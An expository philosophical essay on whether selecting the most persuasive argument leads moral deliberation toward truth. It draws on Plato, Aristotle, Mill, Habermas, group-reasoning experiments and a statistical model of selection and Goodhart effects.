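# Persuasiveness and Truth in Moral Deliberation by Argument

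## What it means to settle moral questions by argument

Argument-driven deliberation is a way of settling a question by producing arguments, judging how compelling they are and revising beliefs to match. Hospital ethics committees, parliaments, philosophy seminars and people weighing difficult decisions all work roughly this way, and language models can now do parts of the work. The question is whether a deliberator who always adopts the conclusion of the most compelling argument gets closer to the truth. In many fields, people can eventually check an argument against what happens. An engineer who relies on a persuasive but mistaken argument about a bridge finds out when the bridge sags. Moral questions seldom have a ground truth, meaning an answer established independently of the deliberation, so a deliberator who has gone wrong may have little except further argument to help them discover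 the mistake.

### The procedure in four steps

Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Evaluating Arguments* sets out two arguments about Baby Theresa, an infant whose organs could help other children. The first argument's premises are that we ought to benefit someone whenever we can do so without harming anyone else, and that a transplant would benefit the other children without harming Theresa. Its conclusion is that we ought to transplant the organs. The second argument starts from the premise that it is wrong to use people merely as means, and its conclusion is that we ought not to transplant them.

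In the first step of the procedure, the deliberator lists arguments about the question, drawing on their present beliefs and whatever sources are available (colleagues, books, a model). The list is always a small part of what could have been said. For example, if nobody on a committee thinks of the second argument, the committee will deliberate only about the first.

That list then goes to a judge (a person, group or model), who decides which argument is more compelling. The judge may check the arguments for mistakes, but a mistake the judge misses doesn't count against the argument. The judge then produces a ranking or just names a winner.

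In the revision step, the deliberator updates her existing beliefs in light of the winning argument. The strictest deliberator adopts its conclusion outright, while a more cautious one only becomes more confident in it. Either way, the change can spread to her beliefs about other cases. For example, someone who accepts the first argument about Theresa also accepts a general principle. If the dead cannot suffer harm, that principle also supports taking organs from every corpse, whatever the person wanted while alive.

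Finally, the deliberator may repeat the procedure, drawing premises for new arguments from the revised beliefs. These beliefs also affect what the judge finds plausible. After one or more rounds, the procedure ends in a settled view or another question.

### Validity, soundness and persuasiveness

Logicians distinguish between valid and sound arguments. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. "All toasters are made of gold; everything made of gold is a time-travel device; so all toasters are time-travel devices" is valid but unsound, because its premises are false. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, but an unsound one may have a true conclusion too, so finding a flaw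 in an argument does not show that its conclusion is false.

An argument's persuasiveness is how far it moves a given audience toward its conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is true. Unlike soundness, persuasiveness therefore varies with the audience.

Someone might argue that whatever human beings have always done is morally permissible, that human beings have always eaten meat, and that eating meat is therefore morally permissible. The argument is valid, and an audience that likes meat may well find it satisfying. But the first premise is false, since people have also waged war and taken slaves as far back as written records go. Eating meat may still be permissible, but this argument gives no reason to think so.

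A sound moral argument can fail to persuade. One example is the argument that it is wrong to own a person, the workers on this plantation are persons, and so it is wrong to own them. Few readers today would dispute either premise, and if any moral argument is sound, this one is. But it would not have persuaded a meeting of slaveholders. Sound arguments can also fail to persuade because they are circular. "Cruelty is wrong, therefore cruelty is wrong" is valid and has a true premise, but anyone who doubts the conclusion doubts the premise too.

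A judge with some training can check whether a conclusion follows from moral premises, but checking whether those premises are true is much harder. Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, bases an account of expertise on this difference. His "Strong Moral Experts" know, or at least reliably believe, the correct moral position and reason soundly from it. "Weak Moral Experts" know a range of positions that people consider possibly correct and can validly infer what each implies. He thinks that moral philosophers are well placed to be weak experts and can help the public by laying out the advantages and drawbacks of each theory. His account does not depend on their being strong experts. He argues that even if one group did arrive at the right moral beliefs more often than others, there would be no generally reliable way to identify that group.

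The judge in the Theresa case faces the same difficulty. Both arguments can take a valid form, but their conclusions contradict each other, so at least one of them has a false premise. Logic alone does not identify which, so the judge has to rely on which premise seems more convincing rather than on proof. Sometimes the judge cannot even check the reasoning, as when people know or suspect that an argument contains a fatal error but neither side can feasibly locate it. This is called an obfuscated argument.

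### Reflective equilibrium, idealized reflection and AI debate

The best-known philosophical method related to this procedure is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls proposed in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. The name can refer to a state of one's beliefs, a method or a theory of justification (*What Is Reflective Equilibrium?*, course handout, 2007); here it means the method. A deliberator starts from her considered judgments, which are those she makes when she is calm and reasonably well informed and has nothing to gain from the answer. She looks for principles that would fit and explain these judgments, then adjusts both judgments and principles until they agree. In the narrow version, she makes only minor changes to her starting judgments. In the wide version, she also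 considers rival principles, background theories and, ideally, all the relevant philosophical arguments, and she may give up any of her starting judgments. Some philosophers allow that she may even convert to a worldview like that of Marx or Nietzsche.

Reflective equilibrium differs from purely argument-driven deliberation in how beliefs are revised. When an attractive principle has an implication that seems wrong to her, the deliberator may accept the implication or keep her judgment and drop the principle, and no rule obliges her to side with the stronger argument. Still, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, principles and theories affect the outcome only if they persuade her. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that a person's initial confidence in a moral belief corresponds to its credibility. If he is right, the finished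 system might be a coherent fiction. Defenders answer that a view that has survived comparison with many principles and arguments is typically more credible than one that has not. That seems right, but it is a claim about justification, and advocates of the method do not say that it tracks moral truth perfectly. Rawls allowed that a single person might have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of her reflection might affect where it ends.

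Idealized reflection is the moral thinking that a person or group would do with ample time, information and reasoning ability. Nobody has ever done it, so any claim about its outcome is hypothetical. Some philosophers treat that outcome as evidence of what is right, while others think it is what makes something right. The definition doesn't specify details such as which books the person reads first, whom she talks to and when she stops, and philosophers dispute whether anyone should trust the result. Idealized reflection can also involve more than argument. A person with unlimited time could spend much of it living among the people her decision affects, or trying to imagine their lives, and might change her mind without hearing any new argument.

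In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Its proponents hope that a judge who could not answer the question alone can still recognise the better case, and that the better case will usually be the true one.

### What a false moral conclusion would be

Moral argument can drift toward falsehood only if moral conclusions can be false, and what that means depends on one's view of morality. Moral realists hold that moral properties or facts exist objectively. On this view, a false conclusion gets a moral fact wrong, and a whole society could reach one by argument without any member noticing. Anti-realists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, either deny that moral properties exist or accept that they exist, but not objectively.

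Many anti-realists can still make sense of moral error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, constructivists believe in moral truths but think these truths consist in what agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. On this view, a moral conclusion is false if agents would not agree to it under those conditions. Suppose a city councillor accepts that the right housing policy is the one she would endorse after hearing from everyone affected. If a brilliant speech convinces her to back a policy before she has heard from any of them, she may be mistaken by her own standard.

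Expressivists face a harder task because they hold that moral judgments are desire-like attitudes, which do not represent reality and so cannot be inaccurate. Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism is an attempt to show that expressivists can still keep ordinary talk of moral truth. He explains moral doubt as the fear that an opinion would not last if the person holding it improved. If I fear that I am wrong about eating meat, I fear that I would change my mind if I became better informed, more sensitive, more mature, more imaginative or more coherent.

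Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, pictures this as a hall of imaginary observers, arranged by how much they have the qualities the doubter admires. The doubter admires Irene, and so defers to her. Irene may in turn admire Jon, and the chain may continue to Edna, who would change nothing about her own situation. The chain may also continue forever or loop, in which case the truth is whatever no further step would overturn. More awkwardly, it may fork, since Irene might admire two people whose paths lead to different settled observers, and those observers might disagree.

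*Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (Egan, 2007) identified a well-known difficulty with this account. Call an opinion stable if it would survive every change that its holder regards as an improvement. Other people can have stable opinions that are wrong. The stock example is an ideally coherent Caligula, who thinks torture is the thing to do and would still think so after any change he would endorse. But if being mistaken just means that some improvement would overturn my opinion, then my own stable opinions cannot be mistaken. I would be guaranteed against a kind of error that everyone else can make, which looks smug.

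Blackburn replied that Egan had conflated two claims. Blackburn rejects the claim that an opinion is true if nothing I could *recognise* as an improvement would undermine it, but accepts that it is true if nothing that *is* an improvement would undermine it. Sebastian Köhler countered that this does not explain what state of mind a person expresses by saying "I might be stably mistaken". Bex-Priestley concludes that expressivists cannot coherently think they might be stably mistaken, but that they can accept this result.

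Even if Blackburn's distinction does not rescue quasi-realism, it helps describe what it would be like to be in a stable false attractor, a false moral view to which deliberation tends to lead and which further deliberation does not dislodge. The deliberator has come to hold standards by which everything that would in fact improve her view looks like a step backwards. An expressivist can coherently worry about a milder version of this. Argument is only one source of change, so a view that survives every argument might still change with better information or a more vivid imagination.

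The problem does not arise on some anti-realist views. A. J. Ayer held in 1936 that a sentence such as "stealing is wrong" expresses nothing true or false, so on his view deliberation cannot lead anyone to a false moral conclusion. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to state facts but that there are no moral facts. If so, "stealing is wrong" and "stealing is a duty" are both false, and a person who replaces one with the other loses no true belief. The problem also does not arise if a person's present attitudes settle what is right for her, or if, as a constructivist could hold, winning the argument makes a moral claim true. Even on these views, a speaker can use a false statement about the world to talk someone into an attitude, but the mistake is then in the factual premise.

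### What drift toward falsehood would require

A judge can occasionally accept a bad argument without drifting. The argument's conclusion may still be true, and a judge who makes random mistakes will get some questions wrong without tending toward any particular falsehood.

Drift can occur only if persuasiveness depends on something besides truth. The judge might favour arguments that are vivid or fluent, or that confirm what the audience already believes. If the judge responded to truth alone, a false conclusion could never beat a true one, and the only danger would be that nobody had argued for the true conclusion.

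Something must then amplify that dependence, and selection can do so. A slight preference for vividness matters little when the judge chooses between two arguments of similar style, but the winner out of ten thousand is likely to be very vivid. This is a selection effect, a difference between a chosen argument and a typical one that arises because someone chose the argument for its score. Repetition can also amplify the dependence, if a conclusion adopted in one round becomes a premise in the next and makes the arguments that rest on it look stronger than they are.

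The truth advantage works against all this. It is the extent to which arguing for a true claim persuades better than arguing for a false one, other things equal. Selecting persuasive arguments amplifies whatever the judge rewards, including truth. Whether selection leads toward truth or away from it therefore depends on how strongly the judge responds to truth and to everything else, and on how much the available arguments differ in each.

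## Why some philosophers expected truth to win arguments and others did not

Philosophers have disagreed since ancient Greece about whether true claims persuade better than false ones. The dispute began over rhetoric, the art of persuasive speaking. Ambitious Athenians paid to learn it because mass assemblies and large juries decided much of the city's business.

### Plato on conviction without knowledge

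In Plato's dialogue *Gorgias*, Socrates questions Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, who calls his art the ability to persuade juries, assemblies and other public meetings, mainly about what is just and unjust. Socrates gets him to agree that learning differs from believing, since there are false beliefs but no false knowledge. Persuasion can produce either knowledge or belief. A teacher of arithmetic persuades her pupils and leaves them with knowledge, but an orator leaves a jury with only belief, because nobody could teach so many people about such important matters in so short a time.

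Gorgias says he used to visit patients with his brother, a doctor, and often persuaded them to accept surgery or medicine when the doctor could not. He adds that an orator would beat a doctor in an election for city physician. Socrates points out that this would work only in front of a crowd, meaning people who don't know medicine. With such an audience, a speaker who knows nothing about the subject needs only some device of persuasion to be more convincing than an expert.

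The patients may well have needed the surgery, but Gorgias could presumably have talked them into a useless operation just as easily. Plato's charge, in the terms used here, is that an orator's persuasiveness before an ignorant audience doesn't depend on truth. This is compatible with rhetoric often leading people to true conclusions. Gorgias replies that if a boxer hits his father, we should blame the boxer and not the man who taught him to box. That may clear the teacher, but it doesn't help an audience that cannot tell an honest orator from a dishonest one.

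Plato is less hostile in the *Phaedrus* (Fowler's translation, 1914). Phaedrus repeats the common view that an orator needs to know only what will seem just to the crowd. Socrates asks him to imagine that neither of them knows what a horse is, but that Phaedrus believes it is the tame animal with the longest ears. Socrates could then make a speech recommending a donkey for battle. That would merely be ridiculous, but an orator who is ignorant of good and evil might in the same way persuade an equally ignorant city to do evil.

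Plato's Socrates goes on to describe what a legitimate art of rhetoric would require. The speaker would have to know the truth about his subject, define it, and divide it into kinds until it could be divided no further. He would also have to understand the soul and match each type of speech to the type of person it suits.

Socrates argues that even a speaker who only wants to win should learn the truth. He is answering Tisias, an earlier teacher, who advised speakers to aim at what most people would find probable. Suppose that a weak but brave man robs a strong coward. On Tisias's advice, neither man should tell the court the truth. The robber should ask how a little man like him could have attacked such a big one, and the victim should claim that there were several attackers. Socrates replies that people accept the probable because it resembles the truth, and that whoever knows the truth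 is best at finding resemblances to it.

This reply gives an advantage to *speakers who know the truth*, which is different from a truth advantage. Socrates says earlier in the dialogue that anyone who wants to mislead others without being misled must know exactly how things resemble one another. A well-informed liar would therefore be more dangerous than an ignorant one. A listener who lacks the relevant knowledge also has no obvious way to check whether the speaker meets Plato's condition.

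### Aristotle on why truth tends to prevail

Plato's student Aristotle was more optimistic. In *Rhetoric*, he writes that true and just things have "a natural tendency to prevail over their opposites", and that they are practically always easier to prove and to believe. He thinks people have enough of a natural instinct for truth that they usually reach it. This is very close to asserting a truth advantage, other things equal. When judges decide wrongly, Aristotle blames the speakers on the right side for arguing badly. He concludes that honest people should study rhetoric, both to avoid such defeats and to refute opponents who argue unfairly.

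He also describes circumstances in which the tendency might fail:

- Some people cannot be instructed, even by a speaker with the most exact knowledge. The speaker has to argue from notions that everyone already holds.
- Untrained listeners cannot follow a long chain of reasoning. Orators therefore use enthymemes, which are short arguments that often leave out a familiar premise. Brevity helps the audience, but a premise that nobody states is also one that nobody examines.
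- Judges may be partial. Jurors decide other people's affairs, so they listen for their own satisfaction and give in to one of the parties. Citizens in an assembly decide their own affairs and are better at ignoring irrelevant talk.
- Speakers can make a judge angry, envious or sorry for them, which Aristotle compares to warping a carpenter's rule before using it.

The point about partial judges raises a problem for moral deliberation. Many moral questions concern people (or animals) who are not present, so the person deciding is often more like a juror than a citizen voting on his own safety. Aristotle also says that a speaker's apparent good character may be his most effective means of persuasion, and that it counts most where certainty is impossible and opinions are divided. Most moral disputes are like this, and a speaker who seems good can still be wrong.

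Aristotle calls rhetoric the counterpart of dialectic, the practice of attacking and defending a thesis in argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) compares the two. Dialectic belongs mostly to philosophical and academic debate, while rhetoric addresses a public audience with little or no education. Dialectic uses questions and answers, so the opponent can object at each step, whereas an orator mostly speaks without interruption. The dialectician tests whether a set of claims is consistent, and the orator tries to persuade.

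Choosing Aristotle's dialectic over rhetoric would not avoid Plato's worry, because Aristotle's dialectic, unlike Plato's, doesn't establish that anything is true. It can show that someone's claims conflict, but it can't refute false moral views that are consistent. Dialectic and rhetoric also both start from *endoxa*, opinions that everyone, most people or the experts accept. An argument against slavery would thus have fared little better in Aristotle's Athens than at a meeting of slaveholders. Aristotle himself argued in the *Politics* that some people are slaves by nature.

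### Mill and Habermas on fair conditions

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is often associated with the idea that truth wins in open discussion, but Mill thought that ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging any matter that isn't self-evident. He believed human opinion is still mostly rational because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. They need discussion as well as experience because facts usually have to be interpreted.

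Mill thinks discussion matters more in morals than in mathematics. In geometry all the argument is on one side, so a student who learns the proof has learned everything relevant. In morals, religion and politics, he says, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of explaining away what seems to favour some other opinion. Someone who knows only her own side therefore has no grounds for preferring it.

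Mill sets demanding conditions for this. A person must hear the opposing arguments from people who believe them and who make them as persuasive as they can. If no such people exist, someone should invent the best case that a skilful devil's advocate could make. Even then, Mill does not expect partisans to improve, and he admits free discussion often makes them more sectarian. He expects the benefit to go to "the calmer and more disinterested bystander". His account therefore depends on good judges as well as good advocates, and he says few people can judge well between two sides when they have heard an advocate for only one.

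Mill would also object to a procedure that simply adopts the winning conclusion. He thinks that in the most common case, the conflicting opinions each contain part of the truth. When that happens, a judge who picks a winner discards whatever was true in the loser's view.

Mill calls the claim that truth always survives persecution a pleasant falsehood, and lists religious movements that persecutors put down. He thinks truth's real advantage is that people will generally rediscover a suppressed true opinion until it reappears at a time when it can survive. Rediscovery means that people will argue for the opinion again, but it doesn't make any of their arguments more persuasive. It is also unclear how much this helps with morality, since people can reinvent convenient false doctrines too.

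In the twentieth century the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described fair discussion as one in which nothing has force except "the better argument". Under his conditions, everyone able to speak and act may take part, question any claim, introduce any claim, and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. Participants must mean what they say, and their only motive must be to find the truth together. Habermas holds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as participants in such a discussion.

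On Habermas's view, moral rightness consists in what people would agree to under ideal conditions, so right answers win under those conditions more or less by definition. This puts him close to the constructivists. Real discussions can still go wrong, and it is hard to tell how close one comes to the ideal. A committee might let everyone speak, threaten nobody, and still side with the more eloquent of two sincere members. Habermas would say that eloquence does not make an argument better. But the members have only their own sense of which argument is better, so they could follow all of his rules for participation without noticing that eloquence had decided the matter.

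### Being reasonable while trying to win

Plato contrasted seeking truth with seeking victory, but from the late 1990s the argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser proposed that arguers usually try to do both. On their account, an arguer wants to resolve a disagreement by reasonable means and also in her own favour. They call her attempts to combine these aims *strategic manoeuvring*.

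An arguer manoeuvres by selecting from the points available to her, adapting them to what her audience already accepts, and choosing how to present them. A doctor who wants a hospital to adopt a new consent form might emphasise patients' rights to the ethics committee and fewer lawsuits to the finance director. That is acceptable if both points are true and relevant. On van Eemeren and Houtlosser's account, the manoeuvring *derails* when the arguer breaks the rules of reasonable discussion in order to win, for instance by misrepresenting an opponent's view or refusing to defend a claim when someone challenges it. They treat fallacies as derailments of this kind, which helps explain why fallacies persuade, since a fallacious move usually looks like a legitimate one.

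One of their cases is an advertisement in which the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds advised young people not to smoke. The company's reasons were that smoking had always been an adult custom and had become controversial even for adults. It did not mention lung cancer. A reader who checked the stated reasons for errors might find few. The problem is that the company selected weak reasons for a conclusion that has very strong ones.

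A judge who checks arguments one at a time can catch a false premise or a bad inference, but is much less likely to notice a true and relevant point that the speaker chose to leave out. Mill's requirement that both sides have committed advocates would help, since the opposing advocate would have a motive to mention the cancer.

### Biased producers and demanding listeners

In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer a psychological theory that would support Mill's hopes for discussion. They propose that the function of reasoning is to devise arguments to persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others offer. People usually think of reasoning as a way to improve their own beliefs and decisions, but much evidence shows that it often distorts them.

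If so, it makes sense that people mostly look for arguments that support what they already think, since objections to their own view rarely help them persuade others. Mercier and Sperber argue that when people reason alone to defend an opinion, this bias can preserve false beliefs. It also favours decisions that are easy to justify, which are not always the best ones. Listeners, however, need to learn from others without being exploited, so they cannot simply accept or reject every argument. The theory therefore predicts that people are more careful and more accurate when they evaluate other people's arguments than when they produce their own.

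Trouche, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2016) tested this prediction in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments about the same problems that were presented as other people's, though one was their own. Many participants noticed, but of those who didn't, 56% in one experiment and 58% in the other rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when their original answer had been wrong, so hostility to strangers doesn't fully explain the rejections.

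On this theory, a person deliberating alone is in a poor position because she both comes up with the arguments and judges them. A group whose members disagree can do better, since each member's bias leads them to argue for one side and the others criticise those arguments. The Wilson Quarterly (2011), summarising the theory for general readers, reported that better arguments win out in groups over time. The most striking evidence comes from a logic puzzle.

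### Groups and the Wason selection task

In the selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show, for example, A, K, 4 and 7. Participants have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Nothing behind the 4 could break it, but many people choose the 4 and ignore the 7.

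In *Collaborative Reasoning*, Moshman and Geil (1998) gave the task to 143 undergraduates, 32 working alone and the rest in 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the groups.

Suppose a group solved the puzzle exactly when at least one member would have solved it alone. If each person has a 9% chance of solving it, a group of *n* people would succeed with probability 1 − 0.91ⁿ, which is about 38% for five people and 43% for six. The groups did much better than this, which suggests that some found an answer that none of their members would have found alone. With only 32 individuals and 20 groups, these percentages are rough, but the gap is large.

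*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) reports four experiments on whether groups solving reasoning problems just follow their most confident member. In two of them, individuals read arguments against their own answers, without any sign of how confident the arguer was. Many switched to the correct answer after reading a good argument, and hardly anyone switched to an incorrect one. In the other two, one with adults and one with ten-year-olds, people solved problems alone and then in groups. A member who had the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even when she wasn't the most confident. Many participants could then solve new problems of the same kind, so they had evidently understood the argument.

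This is a large truth advantage, and it fits Aristotle's view that truth tends to win arguments. But every problem in these studies had an answer that one person could prove to another in a few minutes.

### Whether anyone can demonstrate a moral answer

Psychologists who study groups had already noticed that truth wins on some tasks and not on others. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and Social Combination Processes on Mathematical Intellective Tasks*, distinguish *intellective* tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, from *judgmental* tasks, which call for evaluative, behavioural or aesthetic judgments and have no such answer. They propose that the more demonstrable an answer is, the fewer members it takes to convince the group. One correct member is typically enough on mathematical problems, but she typically needs a second member's support on vocabulary questions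 or verbal analogies. On judgmental tasks, a majority usually decides.

The first of Laughlin and Ellis's four conditions for demonstrability is that the group agrees on a system, such as arithmetic or logic, for settling the question. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates says that people settle disagreements about number by calculating and disagreements about weight by using scales, but that disagreements about what is just or good make them enemies. Moral deliberators share logic and perhaps a few principles, but they have no shared system for settling which consideration should decide Theresa's case, the benefit to other children or the requirement not to use her merely as a means. Some groups do have a shared system. If a hospital committee agreed to apply the hospital's written code, for example, a single member who had read it carefully could show the others what it implies, though not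 that the code is right.

Second, the group must have enough information to reach the answer within the system. Moral questions often depend partly on facts, such as whether an animal feels pain, and better information can settle those facts. But two people could know every medical fact about Theresa and still disagree about the transplant.

The third condition is that members who are wrong know enough about the system to recognise the right answer when someone proposes it. In the selection task, a doubter can imagine a vowel behind the 7 and see at once that it would break the rule. The nearest moral equivalent is probably showing a person that two of her views conflict. If she says that equal pain always matters equally, but ignores the pain of patients who cannot speak, a colleague can show her that she has made a mistake somewhere. As in reflective equilibrium, she could correct it by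 revising either view, and there is no further check to show her which one is wrong.

Finally, the member with the right answer must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. Moral deliberators can sometimes meet this condition, although Plato's juries had too little time and Mill's dissenters risked their reputations or livelihoods by speaking up. Meeting this condition alone isn't enough, because even a patient and articulate person needs something to demonstrate and an audience that can recognise it.

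Moral questions therefore meet the second and fourth conditions in part, and the first and third mainly where people already share a framework. A correct minority might well win on the parts of a moral argument that concern facts, consistency or what a principle implies. The selection-task results give little reason to expect the same when people disagree about which basic premise to accept, and Laughlin and Ellis's proposal suggests that the majority's existing view will usually prevail. Truth may still have some advantage there, because demonstrability is a matter of degree and a true premise might be slightly easier to believe than a false one, as Aristotle thought.

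None of these writers measured how large that advantage is. Aristotle asserted that truth tends to prevail, Plato imagined an election that the doctor would lose, and Mill relied on history. An experimenter could give equally skilled speakers opposite sides of a question whose answer is known, and count how often judges choose the truth. She could also vary the things these writers disagreed about, such as whether judges hear both sides, how much they know and how long they have. Researchers have since run experiments like this with AI debaters and single AI persuaders. Because we have no moral ground truth, these experiments can measure truth's advantage only on questions of fact, and we have to infer how far it extends to moral questions. The four conditions give some idea of how much of the advantage might be lost.

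## What happens when the most compelling argument is selected

If true claims have a small advantage when a judge compares two arguments, picking the most compelling argument from a long list might erase that advantage or increase it. The winner will be unusually persuasive, perhaps because it is a good argument, because it appeals to the judge in some other way, or both. A small model helps separate these causes. Its numbers are illustrative, so it shows how selection can work but gives little evidence of how strong the effects are in practice.

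### A model of selection

Suppose every argument has a truth-related quality *Q*, which is higher the more likely its premises are to be true and the better they support its conclusion. It also has an appeal *R*, which covers everything else that moves the judge, such as a touching story or a conclusion she would like to believe. Its persuasiveness is the sum of the two:

*P* = *Q* + *R*

Quality (*Q*) and appeal (*R*) both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a mean of 0. The standard deviation is 1 for *Q* and *s* for *R*. The two are independent, so an argument's appeal does not predict its quality. The judge sees only *P*.

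She can still estimate *Q*. With normal distributions, the expected value of *Q* is *P* times the covariance of *Q* and *P*, divided by the variance of *P*. The covariance is 1, because *R* is unrelated to *Q*, and the variance of *P* is 1 + *s*². So:

E[*Q* | *P*] = *P* / (1 + *s*²)

If *s* is 2, appeal varies twice as much as quality, and on average a fifth of an argument's persuasiveness comes from its quality. Suppose the judge picks the most persuasive of 100 arguments. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.5 on average, and the standard deviation of *P* is √5, or about 2.24, so the winner's expected persuasiveness is about 5.6. Its expected quality is a fifth of that, about 1.1.

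An argument with a quality of 1.1 is better than about 87% of arguments, so selection has helped. The winner will be worse than average only about one time in nine. But a judge who reads *P* as a measure of quality will think the argument scores 5.6, and so overrate it fivefold. The overrating also grows in absolute terms as the list gets longer:

| Arguments on the list | Winner's persuasiveness | Winner's expected quality | Amount due to appeal |
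|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 6.9 |

A judge who knew *s* could correct for this by dividing every score by five. The ranking would stay the same, so she would pick the same argument but be less impressed by it. The correction helps a cautious deliberator, who adjusts her confidence to the strength of the argument, but makes no difference to the strictest deliberator, who adopts the winner's conclusion however good she thinks the argument is.

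The most compelling argument on a long list is also unlikely to be the best one. *Q* and *P* are correlated, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains that unless two traits are perfectly correlated, the chance that the same item ranks first on both shrinks as the list grows. For example, the tallest basketball player is rarely the best, though the best players are still much taller than average.

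In the same model, suppose one side argues for the true answer and the other for a false one, and the true side's arguments are better by 1 on average. If each side offers one argument, the true side is more persuasive about 62% of the time. This rises to about 71% if each side offers the best of 10 arguments, and about 78% with the best of 100. The best of many arguments varies less than a single argument, so luck matters less and the true side's better average matters more. Selection alone therefore need not favour falsehood, and here it favours truth, though this result would change if any of several assumptions failed.

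### When a few arguments have enormous appeal

Suppose that an argument needs a persuasiveness above 10 to win. An argument with a quality of 0 needs an appeal above 10, while one with a quality of 1 needs an appeal above only 9. Appeal is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 in the example, so an appeal above 9 is about twelve times as likely as one above 10. Good arguments therefore make up a much larger share of the winners than of the whole list.

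Some distributions have heavy tails, which means that the chance of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the chance of an appeal above *x* is 1/*x*² for large *x*, an appeal above 9 is only 23% more common than one above 10. If the bar is 100, an extra unit of quality raises an argument's chance of clearing it by only 2%. Nearly all very persuasive arguments will be persuasive because of their appeal, and their quality will be much like that of the arguments that failed.

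Bayes's theorem gives the same result in general. Among arguments whose persuasiveness exceeds a bar *t*, the share with quality *q* is proportional to the share of the whole list with that quality, times the chance that *R* exceeds *t* − *q*. If *R* has heavy tails and the bar is high, that chance is almost the same for every ordinary value of *q*, so the judge's selection barely changes the distribution of quality.

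*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a precise version of this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target. In the paper's model, each item's score is its true value plus an independent error, and someone accepts only items that score above a bar. If the error has a heavy enough tail, and the true value has a finite mean and a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the bar rises without limit, the expected true value of the accepted items approaches the average for all items. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the accepted items grows without limit.

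"Catastrophic" may suggest a worse result than the one they prove, which is that the selected item is no better or worse than a random one. That is still bad for a deliberator, because the outcome depends on which arguments happen to be on the list. If nine-tenths of the available arguments support the popular view, that view will win about nine times in ten, whether or not it is true.

Moderate selection still helps in the heavy-tailed case. When quality and appeal are independent, a better argument always has at least a slightly higher chance of clearing a given bar. As the bar rises, the expected quality of the arguments that clear it therefore climbs above average and then falls back. A judge who suspects heavy tails could set a moderate standard and choose at random among the arguments that meet it. She would usually pass over the argument she finds most convincing, but that argument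 is the one most likely to have reached the top because of unusually high appeal.

Whether the appeal of moral arguments has heavy tails is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues studied a related case, the scores used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers train a language model to produce text that scores well with a reward model, a second model trained to predict people's ratings. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random text with each of two reward models, one small and one medium-sized, and scored another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model with the medium-sized one. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the medium-sized model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high scores and found only modest scores, though they could not search all possible text.

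This is mildly reassuring about artificial judges, but a reward model scoring ordinary text is very different from a person hearing a moral argument. Most arguments for donating to a charity may differ little in appeal, while one in ten thousand might describe a child so memorably that listeners can think of nothing else.

### When better arguments are less appealing

Even if quality and appeal are unrelated across all arguments, they are negatively related among the finalists. Suppose two arguments both have a persuasiveness of 5.6. Since persuasiveness is the sum of quality and appeal, the argument with more appeal must have less quality. A judge who finds two arguments equally convincing, but can tell that one is moving her with a good story, should therefore prefer the duller one. This does not make selection harmful.

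Selecting the most compelling argument becomes harmful when, across all the available arguments, the better ones tend to be less appealing. A careful writer adds that a principle has exceptions, that the evidence is mixed and that the other side has a point. These additions make the argument more accurate but less stirring to many readers. Experiments with language models as persuaders have measured a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy.

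Let *ρ* be the correlation between quality and appeal. The expected quality of an argument is then:

E[*Q* | *P*] = *P* × (1 + *ρs*) / (1 + *s*² + 2*ρs*)

This turns negative when *ρ* is below −1/*s*. With *s* = 2, any correlation below −0.5 means that the more persuasive an argument is, the worse it is likely to be. If the correlation is −0.8, the most persuasive of 100 arguments has an expected quality of about −1.1, as far below average as it was above average when quality and appeal were independent. Choosing from a longer list then lowers the expected quality further. When appeal varies more, a weaker negative correlation is enough to make more persuasive arguments worse on average. With *s* = 4, the threshold is −0.25.

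Dependence can also do damage without any overall bias. Kwa and colleagues imagine an evaluator who is right on average at every level of true value but makes errors only about middling items. If she were judging arguments, she would score the very good and very bad ones accurately, and sometimes wildly overrate or underrate an ordinary one. The highest scores would then go almost entirely to ordinary arguments that she had overrated. However high she set the threshold, the expected quality of the arguments above it would stay in the ordinary range, even though her errors have light tails.

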